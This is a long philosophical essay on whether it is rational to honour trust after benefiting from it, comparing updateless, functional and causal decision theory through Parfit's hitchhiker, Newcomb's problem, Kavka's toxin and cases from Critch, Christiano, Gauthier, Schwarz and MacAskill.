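| Leave the $1,000 when the large box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $550,450 |
| Always take the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $451,000 |

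Leaving the $1,000 is better by $99,450 on average. It costs $1,000 in the 45% of cases where the box is full by luck, an average loss of $450. It gains $999,000 in the 10% of cases where the predictor has seen what the chooser is like, an average gain of $99,900. The chooser should therefore leave the $1,000 even if she sees the million and correctly thinks the predictor was probably guessing. The box is more often full by luck than by insight, but the cases of insight are worth much more.

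Critch directly compares being trusted to Newcomb's problem. Someone talks to you, gets some sense of what you are like, and gives you a great opportunity in the hope that you won't exploit it. On his account, your reason to be loyal grows with the value of the opportunity and with how well that person understood you.

The value of the opportunity matters a great deal, as in the case of a loan. *Newcomb's Paradox occurs in real life* (2026), a blog post by a self-described outsider to the community around Yudkowsky, compares lending to Newcomb's problem. A borrower gets $1,000 today and owes $1,200 at the end of the year. The lender can sue a defaulter or damage their credit score, but sometimes has to write off the debt, and the lender's main protection is predicting beforehand whether the borrower will repay. The post concludes that the exchange works with a "moderately decent" predictor.

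How accurate the predictor has to be depends on how much the borrower gains by repaying and by defaulting. Suppose she values $1,000 today as much as $1,300 next year, and the lender's only protection is his forecast of whether she will repay. If she gets the loan, she is $100 better off if she repays and $1,300 better off if she defaults. Suppose also that the lender predicts as well as Critch's predictor, so he lends to 55% of people who will repay and 45% of people who will not. Then a policy of repaying is worth $55 on average and a policy of defaulting is worth $585, so an updateless borrower defaults. Critch's 10% is enough in his own example only because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

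Critch also advises leaving the $1,000 when the large box is empty. His predictor looks for a forecast that will come true. If a person would take one box when she sees the million and both boxes when she doesn't, either forecast would come true, so the predictor could leave the large box empty without making a mistake. If she would leave the $1,000 in both cases, only the forecast that she will leave it can come true. Critch compares this to being trustworthy even towards someone who did not trust you.

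With the 10% predictor, this extra firmness lowers her average from $550,450 to $550,000. It gains her nothing if the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing a full box, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version. If he does choose between forecasts that would come true, the $450 is worth paying as long as he would otherwise pick the unfavourable one more than about once in 220 times. The advice has little use in most human dealings, because a hitchhiker left in the desert has nothing to repay.

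### The real chooser and the imagined one

Critch thinks that people who take both boxes make the logical mistake of being certain that they are standing in front of the real boxes. A predictor may make his forecast by imagining the chooser in front of a full box. The imagined chooser sees what the real one would see and reasons the same way. If you are the imagined chooser, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Likewise, a trustee wondering whether to betray a friend might be a figure in the friend's imagination while the friend is still deciding whether to trust her.

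The natural objection is that you can tell you are conscious, whereas a figure in someone's imagination is not. Critch replies that your decision procedure cannot use this difference. If it began with "if I am conscious, take both boxes; otherwise take one", the predictor would have to follow the branch for a conscious chooser to predict your choice correctly, even if nothing in his head was conscious. The imagined chooser would then also proceed as if she were conscious, so consciousness is no use as a test within the decision. This does not show that a person should doubt that she is real, and Critch allows that some part of her mind may know that she is.

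He puts the chance of being real at 50% and credits the figure to a result by Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey, which echoes one that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this idea can go. At even odds, a causal agent facing the standard problem with a closed box compares two effects. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes a gain of $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

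0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

She takes one box without changing her views about causation, but she has to care about the money the real chooser will receive, since a simulated chooser receives none. Critch says that she should care, because people whose copies care about each other do better. That is a reason to want such values beforehand, but it doesn't settle what a purely selfish simulated chooser should do. This is the difficulty about selfish values that Dai found in UDT.

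The agent's chance of being a simulation becomes controversial when the predictor is fallible. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor who is right 75% of the time as one who tosses a coin. On heads he fills the box at random, and on tails he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. "Halfing" keeps the chance of tails at 1/2 and divides it equally between the simulated agent and the real one, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being simulated. "Thirding" uses the expected number of agents in each position and gives 1/3. If Critch's predictor simulates the chooser 10% of the time, and the boxes are closed, halfing gives a 1/20 chance of being the simulation and thirding gives 1/11. A causal agent takes one box under either method, because it does so whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 1,001.

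Most real forecasts involve no simulation, so Cooper and colleagues allow the behaviour of other parts of the world, including other people, to depend on the agent's policy in almost any smooth way. The agent then assigns some probability to being each of these parts of the world, and more to those whose behaviour responds more strongly to small changes in her policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that the policy with the best expected result beforehand is always one that a causal agent with these beliefs could follow without wanting to deviate. Their result also covers agents who see different things before choosing, as a trustee does when she learns that someone has trusted her.

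Bad policies can pass the same test. In one of their examples, a prisoner, Dorothea, has a twin who reasons much as she does and must decide twice whether to cooperate. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and she has no causal reason to deviate from it. But she also has no causal reason to deviate from never cooperating, or from cooperating about 36% of the time, which is her worst policy. The theorem rules out policies that a small change would improve, and the worst policy passes because her expected utility is flat at that point.

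The method fails for some problems in which a tiny change in the agent's policy produces a jump in someone else's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, no reasonable set of beliefs about who one is will lead a causal agent to the best policy. Trusters could create such jumps if they could read a person's exact probability of honouring their trust and helped only when it was above some cut-off.

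It is harder to say whether a trustee should think she might be part of the truster's mind. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, since perhaps only behaviour or function matters. A friend's rough impression of her does not. Their general method can still assign her some chance of being that impression, but they designed it to find beliefs that would justify the best policy. The method shows that a causal agent can honour trust without contradicting herself, but someone who doubts she should follow the policy that looked best beforehand has little independent reason to adopt those beliefs.

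### Christiano's integrity rule

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without requiring anyone to doubt who they are. In *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013), he first proposed a moral theory that recommends whichever action would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. A friend would not confide in someone who followed a theory that recommended betraying confidences, so Christiano's theory recommends keeping them.

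In *Integrity for consequentialists* he turned this into a rule for his own decisions. He compares the consequences of each action, as any consequentialist would, but he pretends that choosing an action causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

Suppose someone who uses updateless reasoning is thinking of breaking a promise to you. People usually make promises because they want to be believed, so he considers how bad it would have been if you had known all along that he would break it. Or suppose you have told him a secret, and sharing it would do some good. You probably would not have told him if you had known that he would share it. He counts that loss too, even though he knows that you did tell him, by deciding as if he did not yet know whether you would. A person can reason this way without working out the probabilities.

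The rule also permits some things that a strict code would forbid. Christiano finds it hard to say anything about an absent person that he would not say to their face, but the rule allows it if that person would be content to know that he says such things in such circumstances.

He describes several cases in which the rule needs care:

- If he does not want to answer a question, and declining would itself give the answer away, he will probably lie. (A reader suggested that he could instead decline to answer some harmless questions as well, so that a refusal reveals nothing.)
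- A promise counts as one cost among others, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.
- If he and a partner are each trying to think of the same number between 1 and 20, he does not assume that picking 17 will make the partner pick 17.
- He would not bomb Moscow over an invasion of Latvia on the assumption that a policy of revenge guarantees peace.

For cases like the last two, he refers readers to UDT combined with a reasonable account of uncertainty about logical facts, the part of the theory that nobody has completed.

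#### Shares of influence

Christiano does not believe that his decisions change the past, but he thinks that nearly everything that shapes your expectations of him gives him a reason for integrity. You rely partly on your experience of him and on his reputation. Betraying you would change what you expect of him later and might damage that reputation. You also rely on your experience of similar people, whose decisions are correlated with his, so betraying you would affect how you treat them too. If you forecast his choice by working through his reasoning, your forecast depends logically on what he decides. If you read his character without bias from what he says and how he behaves, being someone who would betray you causes you to see him that way. Together, these influences account for all of your expectations, so he concludes that he can pretend his choice determines your beliefs and make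 much the same decisions as if he had considered each influence separately.

However, the 100% measures what shaped the truster's belief before the offer, while several of the reasons concern beliefs she will form afterwards. Suppose a friend bases 60% of her opinion of you on past dealings and 40% on reading your character. If you expect to deal with her again, and she will find out what you do, betraying her today worsens the record she will use for her next forecast. The replacement is then roughly fair. If this is your last dealing and nobody will find out, past dealings still shaped 60% of her opinion, but that share gives you no reason to honour her trust.

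Christiano answers that such extreme cases are rare, and that the reasons for integrity return quickly as cases become less extreme. Suppose Alice has only a 5% chance of detecting Bob's bad behaviour, instead of 50%. If she detects it, she should react about ten times as strongly. A punishment imposed one tenth as often has to be ten times as large to deter him equally, and because she has seen so few similar cases, she learns more from each one. One critic in the comments objected that people can't adjust their reactions in this way, because they have little idea how likely a wrongdoer thought he was to get caught. The critic also complained that Christiano's list contains only the usual consequentialist reasons for honesty and does nothing to support the rule. That is true of the effects on reputation and later dealings, but not of the logical link between the other person's decision and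 your reasoning. Christiano says that some of his reasons count only because he uses UDT.

Six years later he still broadly endorsed the post, though he was less sure about the whole subject. He no longer thought that principles like this needed a consequentialist justification, and he suspected that his earlier attempts to give one involved some motivated reasoning. He had also become less willing to retaliate. But he found a range of consequentialist arguments for common-sense morality more convincing than before, partly because he was more sympathetic to the idea of cooperating with distant agents whose decisions are correlated with one's own.

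#### Hoffman's objection

Benjamin Ross Hoffman thinks the rule is on the right track but gives bad neighbours too much power. In *Taking integrity literally* he considers someone in Nazi Germany who is deciding whether to hide Anne Frank's family. If hiding them caused everyone to know what kind of person she was, her neighbours would be appalled, and under the rule she must count their disappointment as a reason against hiding them. Christiano had replied that she need not imagine telling her neighbours that she is a dissident, only that she would act subversively *if* she were one. Hoffman answers that it was also unsafe to let a Nazi regime believe this, since it punished independent minds even when they agreed with it. He argues that without a principled way to disregard hostile expectations, a person following the rule will give in to any group that threatens her severely enough.

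The rule is limited in the way the objection describes. It gives a person a reason to be the kind of person her predictors would reward, and this is a reason to honour trust only because the people who trust her happen to reward that.

Hoffman adds that the rule explains why people keep their word but not what he calls integrity of character, which includes keeping beliefs separate from the wish to look good. When he was running late, he used to tell friends that he would arrive sooner than he did. He now imagines watching the journey without trying to hurry it, and his estimates have improved. A trustee needs the same ability when someone asks whether she will honour their trust. If she believes whatever would make her look reliable, the truster learns very little from her sincere "yes".

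### Track record and manner

The premise most open to doubt is that the truster's prediction reflects how the trustee decides. People judge one another largely by past conduct and manner, which may depend very little on the trustee's reasoning today.

One basis for trust is past conduct. Two borrowers might both have repaid every loan, one because she has a policy of always repaying. The other would default if she could do so safely and secretly, but she has never had the chance. Their records are identical, so a lender who relies on records treats them alike. When her chance comes, the second borrower can default knowing that her policy never lost her an offer. Her record reflects how she decides in ordinary cases, but it doesn't show what she does when she has such a chance, which is when she needs a further reason to repay.

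The two borrowers might differ in manner if people who would betray in secret give some sign of it. Soares admits that con-men often seem trustworthy and that honest but shy people can seem untrustworthy, but he answers that the argument needs only a correlation. Yet an honest manner may correlate with honest conduct across a population without meeting his own condition, that *this* person would have given different signs if she had been going to act differently. If her open manner comes entirely from her upbringing, it would be the same even if she were going to betray you.

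Updateless causal and updateless evidential agents disagree about whether such a correlation should count, as they do about the identical twin. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who predicts a person's choice from her genes. Committing to take one box after she is born cannot change her genes, so only the evidential agent, who treats the commitment as a sign of favourable genes, sees any benefit in it.

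The driver's forecast can also fail to reflect the hitchhiker's reasoning if her reasoning changes after he makes it. Suppose she sincerely means to pay when he makes his forecast, but on the way into town she hears for the first time the argument for leaving without paying. His forecast reflects her new reasoning only if he also judged how she would respond to arguments of that sort.

Soares replies to such doubts that most people cannot fake reliability for long. He knows at least two unreliable people who cannot keep a job and blame bad luck. Neither can seem reliable while acting unreliably, and he thinks both would gain from becoming trustworthy. This is plausible, but it is mainly a reason to become trustworthy *before* anyone forms an opinion, and an agent who follows causal decision theory can accept that reason too.

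Readers raised the same point against Critch's 2010 *Newcomb's problem happened to me*. A man he calls Joe wanted to marry Kate, who would accept only if he was certain he would never try to leave her. Joe thought she would always believe a sincere proposal, would believe an insincere one half the time, and would accept 80% of the proposals she believed. He gave the marriage a 90% chance of being happy, which he valued at 125, and a 10% chance of being unhappy, which he valued at −125, so marriage was worth 100 on average. A sincere proposal was therefore worth 80 and an insincere one 40, or 45 if he could leave an unhappy marriage without further loss. But Joe was a causal decision theorist who expected to leave if he became unhappy, so he could not propose sincerely. According to Critch, he noticed the resemblance to Newcomb's problem, made a moral commitment never to leave, and proposed.

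Several readers objected that this is not Newcomb's problem because Joe made his commitment before Kate formed her judgement, so CDT would have recommended it too. They also doubted that Kate could predict a divorce much better than the divorce rate among similar couples would. One reader replied that the resemblance lies in Joe's later decision about whether to leave once the marriage has become unhappy, which matches the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem if Kate really can predict him.

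The value of committing early may explain much of the argument's appeal. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in a class he taught were evidential decision theorists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one box would make the predictor likely to supply the million, and many agreed that this reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent.

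A defender of UDT can reply that the two times are connected. Someone who drops a commitment as soon as keeping it is against her interests never had a firm one, so a truster who can recognise firm commitments learns something about how she will reason later. This seems right, but it means the argument covers only trusters who can recognise such commitments. A bank that scores applicants on income and past payments learns almost nothing about what a particular borrower would do if she could default safely. An old friend of the borrower may have heard her talk through her promises and seen her keep one she could have broken unnoticed. If that is why the friend trusts her now, the comparison with Newcomb's problem is good, and she has the reason Critch describes for keeping faith.

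## Is it rational to keep faith once the benefit is in hand?

Suppose the driver correctly judged that the hitchhiker would pay, and gave her a ride for that reason. Hardly anyone denies that she does better if she is someone who pays than if she is someone who walks off. Philosophers disagree about whether she should pay once she is in town, when paying will leave her $1,000 poorer and nobody can take back the ride. To conclude that she should, one has to infer "it is rational to pay" from "it is rational to be disposed to pay". The philosopher David Gauthier accepted that inference, while Parfit rejected it.

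### Rational irrationality

Parfit discussed the step in terms of the self-interest theory, under which it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself. Under this theory, it is rational to become trustworthy if one can, because trustworthy people get lifts, but every payment a trustworthy person makes at a loss is irrational. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, because he thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

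He took an example from Thomas Schelling's work on conflict. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man thinks the robber will probably kill the whole family even if he gets the gold inside, since they could describe his car to the police. So the man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. When the robber threatens the children, the man tells him to go ahead. Threats and torture are now useless on him, and the robber can only flee. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to end its effects while the robber was still in the house. But what the man does under its influence is irrational.

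Parfit has another case that avoids the objection that a drugged man is hardly acting at all. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. The desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. With a weaker desire, she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. If only happiness counts towards her interests, each bout of overwork is a free and irrational act, but it results from a desire that she would be irrational to give up. The hitchhiker could likewise see her $1,000 as the price of being someone whom drivers rescue, without believing that paying is rational.

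Parfit argues that the self-interest theory cannot support the belief that keeping promises is rational, even if it recommends acquiring that belief. A defender of promise-keeping might say that it does recommend this, because people may be able to become trustworthy only by coming to hold the belief. But if the theory is true, the belief is false, because the two conflict, and if the theory is false, its recommendations support nothing.

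Parfit also tests the idea by imagining himself on a desert island, enslaved by a man who threatens to blow them both up and always carries out his threats. Parfit's best escape is to become someone who ignores threats and believes that ignoring them is always rational. The other man can see the change, so the slavery ends. One day the man forgets that Parfit has changed, and makes the threat again to get a coconut. Parfit refuses and both men die. Parfit had good reason to acquire his belief, but he thinks the refusal was plainly irrational.

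This defeats the inference from "believing this is beneficial" to "this is true". UDT does not rely on that inference, since an updateless agent compares policies directly. But she would also refuse to hand over the coconut if the risk of such a lapse was small compared with a lifetime of slavery, so a defender of UDT has to accept the verdict that Parfit found absurd.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

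In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier considers people in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. He recommends becoming a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with people she takes to be similarly disposed, even when she could gain by exploiting them. He allows for people who can read one another only imperfectly. He judges dispositions by whether they maximise utility, and counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that does. By that standard, it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay.

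MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, objects that the test gives different answers at different times. In the desert, her best disposition is to pay. In town, once that disposition has got her the ride, her best disposition from then on is to leave without paying. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have, she should switch dispositions and then leave without paying. Gauthier can avoid this conclusion only if her first choice of disposition is permanent. She does have reason in the desert to want a permanent disposition, since no other kind would reassure the driver. But this shows only that, in the desert, she would be glad to make herself unable to switch later.

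UDT avoids the switch because the agent never reruns the test with new information. This makes the theory consistent over time, but it does not show why a doubter should still let the prior govern her choice.

MacIntosh also asks what a disposition to cooperate consists of. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion implanted by a hypnotist. A hitchhiker with such a mechanism would pay, but against her present preferences, so MacIntosh doubts that her payment would be free or rational. Or the disposition might be a preference. Suppose she comes to value keeping faith with the driver at $1,500. Paying is then worth $999,000 + $1,500 = $1,000,500 to her, and walking off is worth $1,000,000, so she pays because she wants to, without being constrained.

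MacIntosh thinks Gauthier should adopt the preference reading, even though it means giving up the idea of constraint. Once in town, a hitchhiker with the new preference does not want to switch back. She can also acquire it safely on her own, because it is a preference for cooperating only with people who share it. This seems a good description of many trustworthy people. However, the new preference solves the selfish hitchhiker's problem by making her less selfish, and she has to change before the driver reads her. If she arrives in town with her old preferences, they give her no reason to acquire the new ones.

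### Kavka's toxin and the power to resolve

A sincere promise requires an intention to keep it, and the philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned whether the person promising can form one. In his 1983 puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, you will be paid hours before you are due to drink, and you may then change your mind and keep the money without drinking.

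Tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin, because by then you will either have the money or not. Kavka argued that a rational person foresees this, knows she will not drink, and so cannot intend to. Parfit similarly remarked that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. Gauthier disagreed. He held that a person who has formed the intention should choose, from the acts compatible with it, the one that makes her life go best. Drinking is the only compatible act, so she should drink, and because she knows this in advance, she can form the intention.

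The billionaire pays for an intention, whereas the driver wants to be paid. If an updateless agent could sincerely intend to drink the toxin and then predictably change her mind, that would be her best policy, and UDT would recommend not drinking. She has a reason to drink only if what she will do tomorrow affects whether she can form the intention tonight. It does if, as Kavka assumes, a clear-headed person cannot intend to do what she knows she will not do.

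Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", in which an agent adopts a plan and then carries it out because she adopted it. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, quotes him as wanting rationality to be "a positive capacity, not a liability". The resolute hitchhiker decides in the desert to pay, and in town she treats the matter as settled. MacIntosh asks why she should treat it that way. If she still prefers keeping the $1,000 to keeping her resolution, the resolution hasn't changed her preferences, and walking off still satisfies them best.

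Resolute choice also depends on her having made a plan. Suppose the driver finds her unconscious, recognises her, and drives her to hospital because he knows her character well and expects her to repay him. She wakes up in town having made no resolution, so McClennen's theory gives her none to keep. UDT still recommends paying if the driver's forecast depended on how she would choose. Greene's own proposal, "inceptive maximization", also covers this case, because it recommends the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning. Greene argues that always choosing what is best at the moment of decision makes people less successful whenever others can reliably predict them.

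### Three arguments for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the disputed step with three arguments about the transparent boxes, all of which also apply to the hitchhiker. The first is that causal and evidential agents would both commit in advance to taking one box if they could. If making a commitment is rational, they argue, behaving predictably as if one had made it should be too. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't need commitment devices, which cost money and require foresight.

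Another argument starts from the common view among economists that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An evidential agent can expect exactly that, because she takes one box if she cannot see inside and both if she can, and the predictor knows this. With the figures from the earlier examples, she expects $990,000 with the boxes closed and $11,000 with them open. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided the predictor knew she would be wearing it. An FDT agent would not need the blindfold, because she takes one box either way.

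The remaining argument is that FDT agents get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine a beloved daughter. They say everyone should be pleased to hear that she follows FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good. They think the other two arguments get their force from this one.

Parfit could accept nearly all of this. He agrees that people should bind themselves, and that a parent should want a daughter to be trustworthy. But he denies that any of it makes the later payment rational, so the argument from commitment begs the question against him. The argument from information relies less on the disputed claim, but a causal theorist can reply that the harm comes from the predictor's reaction to what the agent will know. People often lose by letting others find out what they have learned,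 and we don't usually think they are irrational for that reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a requirement that the correct theory should endorse its own use. CDT fails this because an agent who follows it would replace it if she could. Parfit rejects the requirement. He thinks we may hope that the best theory of rationality would recommend believing in it, but we have no right to assume that it would.

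### Cases against the theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out. A blackmailer, who is very good at predicting people but not infallible, will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and avoiding it is not one of his options. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

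Schwarz questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who face the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent faces such a demand. That is the right measure for an engineer who wants to build a successful agent, but Schwarz doubts that it is the right way to judge whether a choice is rational. Even the engineer would need to know the agent's environment, since somebody might set out to punish FDT agents.

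In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, and he is miserable where a causal agent would be content. A reader replied that FDT still does better because it makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. Each is right by his or her own way of counting, since FDT does worse among people who exist and can look better only if the comparison includes people who were never born.

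Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz challenges this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million dollars in the closed box if you are someone who would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but people who would take one box in the original get $1,000 and the rest get $1,001,000. He sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, since each demon rewards a disposition. One of his readers replied that people constantly offer others power or opportunities after judging their character, whereas demons who reward the opposite disposition are rare. That is a good answer for a theory of trust, but it makes the case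 for being updateless depend on what other people happen to reward.

The philosopher William MacAskill published the starkest case in 2019. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb, and she left a note saying she predicted that you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your reputation is irrelevant.

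FDT implies that you should take the left box. A policy of taking it carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of death, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100. The first policy is better for anyone who values her life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill concludes that FDT must be wrong. He defends the principle that when you are certain of each option's outcome, you should choose the option with the best one.

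Defenders of FDT can answer that someone who would take the left box will almost certainly never see a bomb there. They can also point out that MacAskill's principle applies to the hitchhiker. Once in town, she is certain that she will be richer if she doesn't pay, so anyone who accepts the principle must advise her not to. The bomb case makes the principle vivid by raising the agent's loss from $1,000 to her life.

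The cases differ in a way that matters for trust, because a hitchhiker who pays does what the driver forecast, while an agent who takes the left box or refuses the $1 blackmail does the opposite of what the predictor forecast. Updateless hitchhikers therefore routinely reach town and pay, while updateless agents meet the bomb only after a very rare error. Someone could consistently pay the driver and take the right box if she held that a policy binds her only when it has helped bring her a benefit she actually received. Her readiness to pay got her the ride, but if she is looking at the bomb, a readiness to take the left box has brought her nothing. This rule is narrower than UDT, which counts benefits in every branch, and it still conflicts with MacAskill's principle. But it shows that the bomb is a weaker objection to keeping faith than to updatelessness in general.

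### Is it the fault of the theory or of the agent?

A causal theorist can blame the hitchhiker's death on her inability to bind herself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued this way in 2004 about a case involving Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to her one after another within two minutes. The whole apple is worth one unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden and she loses ten units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece makes her better off. She therefore accepts them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, standard decision theory would recommend doing so.

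Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, extracts a general principle from their defence: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. He rejects it. An agent who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem, and success there does not excuse failure in the original one. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault if *no* rule could avoid the bad result without binding. But some rules can avoid it. He describes one, "cohesive decision theory", which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to bind herself to do. It ranks each complete strategy CS by

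Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ), summed over all possible worlds wᵢ,

where ic gives her initial probabilities on the supposition that she follows CS, and iu gives her initial utilities. This is very close to UDT. An agent who follows it needs no binding device and no earlier plan, so the hitchhiker's lack of a device is a poor excuse for her theory.

Schwarz has some sympathy for the defence. He suggests an ideally rational agent would be able to bind herself, in which case the fault lies in the agent's limitations. But he thinks someone who binds herself turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. On his view, a rational hitchhiker might end up paying, though she could not rationally decide to. This account fits compulsion better than most promise-keeping, because people who keep promises usually think about what they promised and could still choose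 otherwise.

Binding also has a limit for causal agents. Meacham describes a predictor who forecasts an agent's choice before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can causally affect that forecast, so a causal agent sees no point in binding herself, even if she can. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

### What a causal agent would turn herself into

A causal agent has reason to become trustworthy before other people judge her. Yudkowsky and Soares note that if she can rewrite her own way of making decisions, then by CDT's standards she should abandon CDT for future problems but keep using it in any that are already under way. They report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

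The agent's successor is nearly updateless. It chooses policies using the beliefs she held when she made the change, whatever it observes later. But it treats everything she knew by then as settled, and it gives no weight to predictions that the change could not influence.

For example, a woman might adopt a policy of honouring trust at thirty, on purely causal grounds. At thirty-five she meets a business partner who gets to know her and then trusts her with his money. Her policy helped to cause his trust, so she honours it. An old friend who last saw her when she was twenty trusts her with the same amount, based on the character he saw then, and would never discover a theft. Nothing she did at thirty could have influenced his opinion, so her policy does not cover him and she keeps his money. This would be true even if he made his forecast only yesterday, because the policy depends on when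 he gathered his evidence. An updateless agent who recognises logical dependence would honour his trust as well, if what he saw in her at twenty tracked how she would come to reason.

### Reasons that reach someone already in town

Most people do not start out following updateless decision theory (UDT), and by the time the hitchhiker wonders whether to pay, it may be too late to change the driver's prediction. There are four main reasons someone might still act as UDT recommends, but not all of them apply to her at that point.

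The most familiar is a general commitment to do whatever she would have wanted to commit to, had she thought of the situation in time. If she made it before the driver read her, it covers paying the driver, even if she had never imagined being stranded in a desert. If she first hears of the idea at the cash machine, making the commitment then gains her nothing, because she has already had the ride.

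Alternatively, her self-interest may cover all the lives she might have had, perhaps because she thinks those other histories are real. If she also thinks her choice now settles what she would do in them, she has a reason to pay that needs no earlier commitment. This reason depends on both her concern for those lives and a decision theory in which non-causal connections count, since nothing she does in town causes anything in another history.

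The hitchhiker can wonder at any time, including after she reaches town, whether she is real or a figure in the driver's forecast. This doubt has little force if he had only a rough impression of her.

Finally, she may arrive at UDT by elimination. She might reject CDT because its followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and EDT because its followers pay the writer of the termite letter. She might also distrust theories that rely on reasoning about which of several possible observers she is. She can reason this way whatever situation she is in. But UDT's prior is unspecified, and a causal theorist will deny that taking both boxes is a mistake.

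#### Loyalty to a past self

The first of these reasons suggests an attractive reading of updatelessness as loyalty to one's past self, but it repeats the original problem within one person. On this view, the woman in town pays because, in the desert, she would have wanted her later self to pay. Her earlier self depended on the later one, cannot enforce anything, and has already had the benefit of being someone whom drivers trust. If the later self asks why she should honour the driver's trust, she can also ask why she should honour her earlier self's.

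Meacham considers the objection that people should do what is reasonable given their current beliefs, not their initial ones. He replies that this objection begs the question if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes. An agent who follows cohesive decision theory also uses her current beliefs, since her strategy assigns different acts to different states of belief. The objection therefore does not refute the theory, but the reply gives a doubter no reason to adopt it.

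He also doubts that the initial beliefs should be the ones a person started life with, because favouring those seems arbitrary. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. She may never have held those beliefs, and if so, loyalty to a past self is only a metaphor. This choice matters little in the hitchhiker's case, because paying is the better policy under any reasonable initial beliefs that leave open whether the driver will help her.

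### Is the dispute only about the word "rational"?

Both sides advise the traveller in the desert to become someone who pays, by whatever means are available. Parfit calls the later payment an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition, while Yudkowsky and Soares call it rational. Once everyone agrees on what the payment costs and what the traveller gains from the disposition, the remaining disagreement is, for some purposes, only about a label. Parents who want to raise a trustworthy child, for example, do not need to settle it.

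Greene thinks the label "rational" should help us predict how well people will do. He contrasts two ways of building a theory of rationality. One starts from principles that seem obvious, such as that a choice should be the best one at the time of choosing. The other asks which ways of deciding reliably produce what people value, given their beliefs. On the second approach, we can predict that rational people will tend to succeed more than irrational people with equally accurate beliefs. This concept is useful, but Schwarz's question about environments applies to it too, because a way of deciding that reliably succeeds among drivers who reward honesty may not do so among demons who punish it.

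The label may also affect what people do. Someone who accepts Parfit's view and wants above all to act rationally has a motive to walk off, which a believer in UDT lacks. A driver who can read that person's beliefs has reason to leave them behind. Parfit recognised that, by the self-interest theory's own standard, everyone might have reason to stop believing it, but he thought the theory could still be true.

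The disagreement extends to what kind of agent to build. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT. But for a world like ours, he would design a causal agent who cares what happens to other people. Such an agent would pay a driver whose welfare mattered enough to her, and would take both boxes from a predictor, which he considers harmless because such predictors practically never appear. Whether she kept faith would depend on how much she cared about the person trusting her, whereas for an updateless agent it would depend on how well that person had predicted it.

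Two selfish agents can both call paying rational and still act differently, so the difference between them is not just verbal. The causal agent who reformed at thirty keeps the old friend's money, while the updateless agent returns it if his judgement of her depended on how she reasons.

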